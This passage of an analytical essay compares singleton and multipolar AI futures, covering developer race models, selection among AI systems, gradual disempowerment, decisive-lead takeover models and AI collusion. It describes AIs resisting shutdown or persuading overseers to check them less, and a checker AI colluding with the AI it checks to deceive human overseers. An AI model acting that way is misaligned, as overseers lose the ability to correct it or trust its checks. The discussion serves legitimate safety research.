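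Most of these dangers come from undivided control, and they would remain if the organisation ran 10,000 very different models. The danger of a first strike comes from the attempt to become the sole power, and would end if the attempt succeeded. Duettmann also says that unipolar government has historically gone together with totalitarianism and genocide, but this is weak evidence about a singleton, because no government has ever ruled the whole world and Bostrom's definition allows a singleton to be democratic. She concedes that a multipolar world has serious dangers, including the spread of AI-assisted biological weapons and constant attempts at takeover. She concludes only that multipolar futures might be the lesser evil and that people should study them more.

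Leibo and several colleagues took up the worry about fixed values in 2025. They reject the assumption that rational agents would agree on a single set of values if they talked for long enough. They picture society as a patchwork quilt, in which communities keep different norms and AI systems adapt to the norms of the community they are working in. Many overlapping bodies would hold authority, and they would manage disagreement rather than end it. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs with similar ethics, whereas Leibo and colleagues treat goal diversity as normal and worth protecting. Somebody would still have to settle disputes between communities, and a few rules, such as a ban on building plagues, would have to apply everywhere.

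### How a population could be safer

Variety among AI systems makes them safer as a group when one working system is enough to prevent harm, but more dangerous when one failure is enough to cause it. Suppose that each of ten different systems has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the rest. If any one of them can defend a power grid alone, the defense fails only if all ten do, and the chance of that is one in ten billion. But if a single failure could help someone release a deadly virus, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one fails, which is 65%. With ten identical copies that share any flaw, both chances are about 10%.

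Keeping systems apart can help with both kinds of danger. Duettmann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which lets each component reach only the parts of the computer it has explicit permission to use. An attacker who breaks into one component therefore gains little. This protection works just as well if one owner controls the whole machine.

An AI system that checks another should be different enough not to make the same mistakes, which is why Drexler wants diversity. Goertzel and Pitt wanted similar minds because the checker must also understand the system it checks. These demands conflict, though perhaps less when the checker reviews finished work, since it can test a program without knowing how the program's author thinks. Such reviews help less if the danger lies in what a system intends to do later. It takes experiments to find out whether current AI agents do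 catch one another's faults.

AI systems can check one another's power only if control of them is divided. Evans and colleagues base their case on the US founders' principle that no concentration of power should regulate itself, or as they put it, "Power must check power." They want governments to have their own AI systems, built around values such as fairness and due process, to audit the systems of companies and of other branches of government. For example, a labour department's AI could test whether a company's hiring algorithm discriminates, and a court's AI could judge whether another agency's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Without such systems, they say, a financial regulator would have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to police AI-assisted traders, who may be colluding in ways too complex for people to spot.

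Their "institutional alignment" extends this idea from governments to agents in general. Developers now align models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. They would rely more on roles and rules that stay the same no matter which agent fills a role. A courtroom, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a juror are supposed to do, and it keeps working when a new judge arrives. An agent's identity would likewise matter less than whether it performs its role.

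The courtroom comparison leaves out two conditions. First, people keep to their roles partly because others can remove a judge who takes bribes, and no judge is strong enough to defeat everyone else. An agent far more capable than its overseers might keep to its role only while that suited it. Second, a trial needs a judge, lawyers and jurors who are different people. If they all ran on one model, they might make the same mistake in every role, so who filled the roles would matter a good deal. Institutional alignment could reduce the need for every agent to have good values, but it still needs enough reliable agents, or people, to enforce the rules.

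### When slower groups make fewer mistakes

A population might also be safer if it gave people and AI systems more time to notice mistakes. The philosopher Kevin Zollman published a simple model in 2007 in which slower communication has this effect. A typical version, with doctors as the agents, goes as follows:

1. Doctors choose between an old treatment, which works half the time, and a new one, which works 50.1% of the time. They know only that the new treatment's success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
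2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence that the new treatment is better.
3. Doctors who think it is probably better try it on 1,000 patients each. The others use the old treatment and learn nothing about the new one.
4. Each doctor sees the results of the colleagues she is linked to, and revises her confidence by the rules of probability.
5. They repeat the last two steps until everyone has given up on the new treatment or everyone is almost certain that it is better.

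Suppose five doctors try the new treatment on a total of 5,000 patients and have 2,450 successes. The expected number is about 2,505, but a result this low or lower happens by chance about 6% of the time. If everyone sees all the results, every doctor who was less than about 60% confident in the new treatment now abandons it. If that includes all the doctors, no one collects more evidence and the mistake becomes permanent.

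In a ring, where each doctor is linked only to two neighbours, the bad results don't reach everyone at once. Some doctors keep testing the treatment, and the others can return to it after seeing the later results. Zollman found that sparsely linked groups like this settled on the better treatment more often than fully connected ones, but took longer.

In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor ran the model with a wider range of settings and found that sparse links help only when the problem is especially hard, with a small group, few trials per round and a tiny difference between the options. Otherwise, fully connected groups are about as reliable, and faster. If the new treatment worked 55% of the time, for example, fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,000 patients would make it look worse than the old one, so there would be hardly any misleading results for sparse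 links to keep from spreading.

Some questions about AI safety resemble the hard case, because evidence of a rare fault is weak and easy to mistake for noise. But a population of thousands of agents is very unlike the small groups in which the effect is clearest, unless the agents are so similar that they form only a few independent opinions.

The model also doesn't show that permanent variety is good. The doctors all reason the same way and differ only in their starting confidence and in what they have seen. In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubborn initial beliefs could also keep a group from settling too early. But when he combined stubbornness with sparse links, the disagreement lasted indefinitely. He concluded that the aim should be temporary diversity.

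### Whether many means slower, and slower means safer

Having many AI systems does not in itself slow progress. Drexler notes that if *N* agents pool what they learn, they need only 1/*N* of the time to gather a given amount of experience. His example is Tesla, which was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and could use their combined driving to improve the software for all of them. In Zollman's model, too, having few links slows a group, whatever its size. A developer who wanted the benefit of few links would have to stop agents from sharing some of their results, and so would give up much of the advantage of running many. If control is divided, competition may speed up development further.

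Drexler thinks human oversight needn't slow a population of AI systems down, because people could set goals for AI research and monitor its results from outside, without taking part in each step. That seems optimistic if the research moves faster than anyone can follow, because the monitors would then have to slow it down or miss things. The blogger Peter McCluskey, whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, thinks that if people had to approve each part of a plan to cure cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from a single agent. Even a few months' delay may be worth accepting to catch a dangerous plan, but it could also tempt a competitor to skip the checks.

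Slower progress is safer only if people use the time well. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to use it to revise their theories of AGI ethics as the systems improved. They also thought the best way to get a measured pace was to start serious work on AGI early, because the same ideas would produce faster progress later, when computers and tools were better. If they were right, a delay could make the eventual takeoff more sudden. Extra time also does little to prevent a gradual loss of human influence if each step is too small to alarm anyone.

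If the leading group progressed more slowly, smaller groups would also have time to catch up. That would weaken the leader's power over everyone else, as Duettmann wants, but more groups could then build a dangerous system, and the precautions would have to work for even the least careful of them.

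## The view that one controlled system is safer than many

Some dangers persist because nobody can end them, even when everyone would like to. If two countries would both prefer that neither had weapons, but each is better off armed whatever the other does, both will arm. A treaty helps only if each trusts the other to keep it, or if someone stronger than both can inspect their arsenals and punish cheating. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems like this one, and that some of them may have no solution while several independent powers share the top level.

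Bostrom has several such problems in mind. One is an arms race with future weapons, which would be costly even if it never led to war. Another is a race to colonise space that would use up the resources everyone was racing for, as one of Hanson's models predicts. A third is that one state or small group could get superintelligence first and use it against everyone else. That group might become a singleton, but Bostrom thinks a singleton set up in advance could share the benefits more fairly. The last is that evolution could go in a bad direction, because the people, firms or machines that compete best may not be the ones that make life worth living. A singleton could change which of them succeed.

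Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. He claims only that a good singleton could do things that competitors can't, not that every singleton would be an improvement.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes how a multipolar economy might lower human welfare once machines can do all human work. A firm that can copy a digital worker will keep making copies until the next one earns no more than it costs to run. Competition therefore pushes wages down to that cost, which may be far below what a person needs to live on. Bostrom compares people to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors took over their work.

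People can own property, and in a booming economy even a small amount of capital might bring in a large income. But this helps only people who have capital, and only if their numbers don't grow as fast as their wealth. Digital minds could multiply as fast as people bought computers to run them, so most minds might live at subsistence level however rich the economy became. Competition might also favour minds that work constantly and enjoy nothing, or that have no experiences at all, because owners who refused to run such minds would lose business to owners who did. In the worst case, society would be technologically advanced but contain nobody who could benefit from it.

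### A race between developers

Competition could also cause harm earlier, while developers are still building the first powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

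A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ reflects how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team rarely wins by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the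 cost balance when

*s* = µ/(*en*).

If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team takes complete precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams (*n*) and their enmity (*e*).

The paper also has formulas for two other cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which everybody knows everybody's. With µ = 2, the three sets of formulas give these chances of disaster:

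| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when a gamble would help them win. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its caution is limited by its lead. If it leads the second team by Δ, it sets its precautions at Δ/*e*, so a close race produces a dangerous AI. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones gamble.

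That case also produces an exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. If µ is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that having fewer teams would usually help, and recommend encouraging groups to merge.

These results depend on several assumptions. The first team to finish wins outright, so the other teams' AI systems can neither cause nor prevent a disaster. Every precaution slows a team down, although in practice some safety work also makes an AI more reliable and therefore more useful. Teams can't make binding agreements, and no government sets a minimum level of precautions. The last assumption is that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. If nobody yet knows how to make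 a powerful AI safe, a lone team with unlimited time may still fail.

The model also includes the number of teams but not the number of AI systems each team runs. If five competing laboratories merged, the race between them would end, even if the merged laboratory kept all five AI systems and ran thousands of copies of each. The model therefore supports dividing control among fewer teams, but is neutral about the number and variety of AI systems. It is also purely theoretical and uses no data on how real laboratories behave.

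### The weakest link

After the race there may be many powerful systems in operation. If a single catastrophic act by any of them is enough for disaster, their number matters a great deal. Suppose each of *n* independent systems has probability *p* of committing such an act over some period. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

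With *p* = 1%, the risk is 1% for one system, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. To reduce the total risk from a hundred systems to 1%, developers would have to make each of them about a hundred times safer than the lone system. But if the lone system's risk is 1% per year and never falls, its risk over a century is also 63%.

The formula leaves out defence by the other systems. If they stop a fraction *d* of attempts, *p* becomes *p*(1 − *d*). When they stop 90% of attempts, the risk for a hundred systems falls from 63% to about 10%. When they stop 99%, it falls to about 1%, which is roughly the risk from one system with no defence.

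How well AI systems could defend against a rogue one depends on the kind of attack. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, expects well-aligned AI systems to hunt down rogue ones, as security firms respond to new computer viruses. That contest has gone on for decades without a lasting victory for either side or a truly catastrophic outcome. He sees only one exception, a rogue AI that improves itself so quickly that nobody has time to react. But security firms can also lose the first few machines to a virus and still learn from them in time to protect the rest. If the first successful attack were an engineered pandemic, the defenders would learn too late, even if the attacker had improved slowly.

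When systems tend to fail together, a disaster is less likely but harder to contain. If the hundred systems run on five models, and all the copies of a model fail together, the risk without defence is 4.9%. With a single model it is only 1%, but a failure leaves no sound systems to defend anybody. People might not notice the failure either. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when agents share a flaw, all of them may reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence, which looks the same as successful cross-checking. It would therefore be a mistake to count on similarity to lower the risk and also on the other systems to provide a strong defence.

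### Production that drifts away from human needs

In the calculation above, harm occurs only if at least one system does something catastrophic. Three other arguments assume that AI systems do roughly what their owners ask.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about what he calls the production web. It begins with software that helps managers run their companies. The software can do nearly all of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing start to trade mostly with one another, because they can close deals faster than companies run by people. Before long they can operate without outside suppliers.

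Governments have trouble following what the companies do. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to show in court that consumers have been harmed. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen, none of which machines need.

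Critch changes the details from one version to the next. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax theirs to keep up. The ending is always the same because competitive pressure to produce causes it, and it hardly matters who responds to that pressure first. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will still get there if one wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI would therefore not be enough, so he recommends reducing the pressure itself. He grants that a single agency could also cover the Earth in factories, but thinks this is more likely in a multipolar world.

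One admiring reader objected that the essay treats the economy as far too efficient, because large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against companies that replace all their staff. Other readers objected that the story does contain misaligned systems, since Critch says that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of their training, and an AI that keeps its board satisfied while steering towards the board's death is a standard example of misalignment. This second objection seems right as a description of the ending, but Critch's point is about how such systems get there. Each board accepts a slightly less faithful system because its competitors have done so, and each would have preferred an agreement that stopped them all.

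Another reply is that looking after people may cost a company too little to make it uncompetitive. Suppose one company reinvests 99% of its returns and another reinvests 95%, spending the difference on human welfare. If a company's growth rate is proportional to the share it reinvests, then by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold, which leaves it smaller than its rival but still in business. Critch's story holds only if the penalty is bigger than this, or if a small lead is enough to drive everyone else out of the market.

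### Selection among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition will change the traits of AI systems. Natural selection requires only variation, inheritance of traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever works best.

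Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfishness, by which he means a tendency to spread at the expense of others, including people. For example, one company might tell its agents never to break the law, and another might tell its agents only not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options. They may rarely break the law, but they will do better when they can profit from it without getting caught, and other companies will copy them. Agents that resist being switched off, or that persuade their overseers to check them less, will also last longer. Hendrycks concludes that it isn't enough for some developers to build altruistic AI, because less altruistic systems will outcompete it.

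The process could be quick. If 1% of agents have the looser rule and multiply 10% faster than the rest in each generation, they will be the majority after 49 generations. That would take human beings over a thousand years, but Hendrycks points out that a generation of software might last minutes.

But the same arithmetic can also favor law-abiding agents. If customers and regulators prefer them, and they multiply 10% faster, the others will dwindle just as quickly. Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this point in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection, but they compare it to the breeding of dogs and cattle. Breeders have mostly chosen tame animals, and AI companies similarly discard disobedient or unhelpful models. They argue that AI would become selfish only if it "went feral" and reproduced without human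 supervision, which they agree with Hendrycks would be dangerous.

Boudry has since answered objections from the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. They argue that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether a farmer can control a cow, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which does affect control. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any person without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can act only on a chessboard. The three also argue that AI has no central breeder, since anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Boudry answers that medieval dog breeding had no central breeder either and produced many kinds of dog. He thinks many people with different tastes are less likely to produce one dangerous type.

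But breeders can select only for what they can observe. A company that retrains its models whenever it catches them deceiving people selects partly for honesty and partly for deception that it doesn't catch. Boudry also thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose. If that happens, his reassurance depends on other AI systems providing the defence he expects, so it has the limits described above.

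A singleton could decide which AI systems may reproduce. An agreement or law that covered only the copying of AI could also do this, and it would require much less than a single authority over everything.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and the state. It argues that these systems serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook, the paper says, because it has always been present. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work needs those citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative.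 Even the worst regimes in history depended on human workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat those people.

If AI takes over the work, a state can live on taxes from AI companies instead of depending on its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. This can happen without any AI seeking power. Managers and officials hand over decisions because AI decides faster and better, and those who refuse fall behind. People would also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would speed up the change.

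Losses in one area make the others harder to defend. People might vote to protect their jobs, for example, but the companies that gain from replacing them will have increasing amounts of money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, so the loss may be hard to notice while the economy grows. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

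In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) finds the economic step unconvincing. If wages vanish, that income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. He concedes that most people might lose their influence, but then a small group of owners and officials would gain it. He doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose control too, when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach agreements. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI alignment has been solved is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also notes that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

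Defenders of the argument answer that ownership on paper may bring little control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king long ago lost the power to decide how to spend it. They also doubt that good advisers would be enough. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors says that even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might not be able to solve collective action problems. If countries in an arms race sent superhuman diplomats, the diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make the first irrevocable threat. The author is unsure which would happen, and thinks the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

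*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects on sociological grounds that the argument includes only feedback loops that make matters worse. Jedlička finds it implausible that whole societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, since people organise, strike and revolt when they think a technology threatens them, often before it has fully arrived. Such opposition makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't make a good outcome much more likely, because Jedlička expects major social conflict, which people may lose.

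Gradual disempowerment also only partly supports the case for one system. A singleton could remove the competition that puts anyone who keeps people in charge at a disadvantage. But it would need human labour no more than a competitive economy would, so it too could neglect people without harming itself.

### Whether anyone could be trusted with the one system

Hendrycks contrasts the future he expects with an optimistic story in which a laboratory called OpenMind finds a simple method for building human-level AI and comes to dominate the market as Google dominates search. Its researchers have already worked out how to make AI serve human flourishing, and all of them are trustworthy and uncorrupted by power. Hendrycks considers this highly improbable, but the case for one controlled system depends on something close to it, because both the system and whoever controls it must be trustworthy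 and remain so.

This requirement is implicit in the race model's definition of success. In the model, a project succeeds if its AI does what the winning team wants, so an AI that served a dictator would count as a success. A lone team has no reason to cut its precautions, but those precautions protect other people only from accidents.

Bostrom himself notes that if a state goes bad in a world of many states, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and the rest can see that life is better elsewhere. None of these remedies works against a bad singleton, because no society exists outside it. A singleton might keep a variety of societies inside it as insurance, but only a good one would have a reason to.

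In the weakest-link figures, a hundred independent systems that stop 90% of one another's catastrophic acts carry a risk of about 10%. If the disasters are equally bad, one system is safer only if the chance that it malfunctions or that its controller abuses it is below roughly 10%. People would have to judge this before they gave up the alternatives, because the choice might be permanent. Bostrom thinks that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might last for ever.

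## The view that many systems would come to act as one

Some writers expect many AI systems to end up acting as one, because one defeats the rest, because they strike a bargain, or because they copy so much from each other that they stop being different. People could then no longer count on some systems to restrain the others. These writers doubt that people can make a lasting choice between a community of AIs and one controlled system, which the arguments for both assume.

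### A lead that grows

If AI improves fast enough, a small lead in time can mean a large lead in ability. Suppose two systems improve at the same rate and one is three months ahead. If ability doubles every year, the leader is about 19% more capable. If it doubles every week, the leader is about 8,000 times more capable. In both cases the ratio between the two systems stays constant over time. It grows only if more capable systems improve at a faster percentage rate, as they do in the growth formula when λ + φ is greater than 1.

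A leader might also cross a threshold that its rivals haven't reached. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares consider this likely in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They use nuclear reactions to show how a small difference can have a large effect. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 13% of its starting size after 100 generations, but if each produces 1.02, it grows about sevenfold. Their best guess is that a similar threshold lies between today's AI and systems that can develop their own technologies, though they say their wider argument doesn't depend on it.

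One of their examples is ChatGPT, which they describe as basically alone in its class when OpenAI released it. They acknowledge that competitors caught up later, so crossing that threshold first did not bring lasting dominance. (ChatGPT, of course, couldn't attack its competitors.)

To dominate, a leader would have to disable its rivals before they could protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper on the polarity problem models this with three lengths of time: how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, how long its rival needs to set up a defence, and how far the rival lags behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that one system will dominate if

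attack time < lag + defence time.

The length of the takeoff drops out, because they assume it is the same for both AIs. The rival can lose even if defence is quicker than attack, because it starts late. If an attack takes about 6 days, a defence 3 and the lag is 60, a single winner is almost certain. If the attack takes 30 days and the lag is 15, the probability falls to about 0.3%. (Both calculations allow for a few days' uncertainty.)

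The time needed for defence depends partly on resources. When both sides have only enough resources to find a few flaws in the defender's software, the attacker has the advantage because it needs just one flaw that the defender missed. A defender with enough resources can find and fix nearly all the flaws.

An AI that could win might still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 1, peace at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0.2. If it maximises expected utility, it will attack only if its chance of winning is above (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 50%. But if a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, it would attack given any chance of winning.

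Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think more rivals make domination less likely. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, and an attacker has to beat everyone. An attack that works on any one rival 90% of the time will work on all ten rivals only 35% of the time, if the results are independent. But if all ten run the same software, they share its flaws, and the attacker's chance may stay near 90%. Weaker rivals could also combine against the leader, as states have often done.

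The argument for a decisive lead would be stronger if the gap between the top developer and the next, measured in months, widened with each generation of models, or if AI systems learned to break into computers faster than others could secure them. It would be weaker if other developers kept catching up in less time than an attack on all of them would take.

### Bargains that leave people out

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people would be no safer if no AI could defeat the others. If 20 superintelligences with different goals existed alongside humanity, he thinks they would naturally cooperate with each other but not with people. People couldn't join the superintelligences' agreements because they can't reason reliably about such systems' code.

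He applies this to plans like Drexler's, in which one AI checks another's work. Suppose an AI that designs tiny machines secretly wants to make staples, and the AI that checks its designs secretly wants to make paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment, both gain by deceiving the people who set up the check.

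The obvious difficulty is that either AI might break the deal. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of this problem. Two agents, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use the following payoffs, with A's listed first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
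| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

The result can change if the agents can read each other's code. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program that can compare itself with the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. If A switches to any other program, B's program defects, and A gets at most 0. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

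Tennenholtz proves that in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could get if all the others tried to keep its payoff low. These outcomes include fair deals, very unequal ones and, in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection. The theory shows that agents who can read each other's code could make a deal, but not which deal they would make or that they would leave people out.

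The rule is also fragile, since a single extra space in one program would make both defect. Later researchers designed a program that cooperates if it can find a proof, within some length limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two of these programs cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate, and a proof would make it true because each program would find the proof and cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues confirmed the result in the proof-checking language Lean.

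AI systems might go further and merge their goals. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that they could fuse, or jointly build a successor that represents them all. Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over 100 units of resources, and a war would destroy 40 units. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 60, so each would expect 30 on average. A successor that spent 50 units on each AI's goals would be better for both. People would get a share only if they were strong enough to demand it or if one of the AIs cared about them.

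Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to worry that taking human property would ruin its reputation with other AIs, just as nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from his hens. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) raises the possibility that AI systems might keep one another in check, as supporters of a multipolar world hope, but still act towards people like an unchecked government. This is in reply to a Foresight Institute book that compares a variety of AIs to the checks and balances of the US constitution.

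### Whether the bargains would hold

In Tennenholtz's model, the computer runs exactly the programs the players submitted. A real AI might show its partner one program and run another. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each agent can always change what it does without changing what the other observes, and neither randomises, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents then defect. Testing an AI from outside has this weakness, because the AI may behave differently in situations the tests left out. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations, programs generally cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

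Imperfect verification can be enough for cooperation. Suppose B cooperates only when it predicts that A will, and it predicts correctly with probability *q*. A then gets 2*q* − (1 − *q*) on average by cooperating and 3(1 − *q*) by defecting, so cooperating is better if *q* is above 2/3. But if A expected betrayal to destroy it, making the payoff −100 instead of −1, *q* would have to be above 98%.

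The current evidence on whether AI can read code this well comes from much simpler cases. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. That would be enough in the mild version of the game but not in the deadly one. Newer models may do better, but these were ordinary programs, and an AI's behaviour depends on billions of weights that are much harder to interpret. Even ordinary programs can be hard to judge when they compete. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing opponents' code proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored it.

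More advanced systems might have better ways to verify each other's commitments. *Proof of Collusion* suggests combining proof-based cooperation with formal verification of neural networks and with cryptography, including zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs could also redesign themselves to be easier for other AIs to check. But these are only possibilities. Yudkowsky himself says that human-level intelligences couldn't make the staples deal, because they couldn't verify the commitment.

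Even agents that would gain from a deal may fail to reach one, for the same reasons that states sometimes go to war. One reason is private information. In the example with 100 units, if each AI has secret weapons and believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 54 units from a war, and no division of 100 gives both that much. Another reason is that promises may be hard to enforce. If one AI will be much stronger next year, its rival can't rely on a promise to share equally then, and may prefer to fight now. A growing lead could therefore prevent a bargain as well as make one unnecessary. Being able to read each other's code would help with both problems, but an AI that revealed its code might also reveal how to attack it.

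It is also unclear why AIs would side with each other against people. A critic quoted in *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* says that AIs with different selfish goals are misaligned with each other too, and that partly aligned AIs could form a coalition centered on humanity. A reply in the same discussion compares AIs and people to three suspects whom the police question separately. If two of them know each other well, their stories will match and the third one's will look like a lie, even if they never meant to harm him. AIs that understood one another better than they understood people could similarly exclude people.

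The law article *AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes making people parties to the agreements. It argues that people and AIs will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disempowering or destroying the other. Rights to make contracts, own property and sue would let AIs and people trade repeatedly on a small scale, so each would have something to lose from a conflict. With the payoffs above, suppose trade has a probability *d* of continuing after each round and ends for good if anyone cheats. Honest trade is worth 2/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth 3, so honest trade is worth more if *d* is above 1/3. If an AI could gain 50 by seizing everything at once, *d* would have to be above 0.96.

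Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would have enough to offer AIs. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* they imagine a city whose laws let mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions, and they predict that its human residents would soon hold nearly all the power. The comparison works better for AIs that no longer need people than for a period when people still own the data centres and power stations, and AIs need human courts to enforce their contracts. Agreements made in that period might not last beyond it.

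The bargaining argument would gain support if AIs with different developers and opposed goals made deals against their owners and kept them even when they could have gained by breaking them. It would lose support if such AIs kept reporting one another, even when they could inspect each other's weights. Cases where agents have worked together to trick an evaluator are weaker evidence, because similar training could produce the same behaviour without a bargain.

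### Systems that exchange parts

AI systems might also become alike by copying from one another. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* (BCIs are brain–computer interfaces), the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares them to bacteria, which can pass genes to their neighbours as well as to their offspring. AI systems can pass each other code and weights, so a useful ability could spread through a population without each member learning it.

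Small add-ons make this easier. One common type, called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a model's original weights *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a LoRA of rank 8 contains about 66,000 numbers, compared with 17 million in the block itself. Users can combine several of them in chosen proportions, for example as

*W* + *a*·*B*₁*A*₁ + *b*·*B*₂*A*₂.

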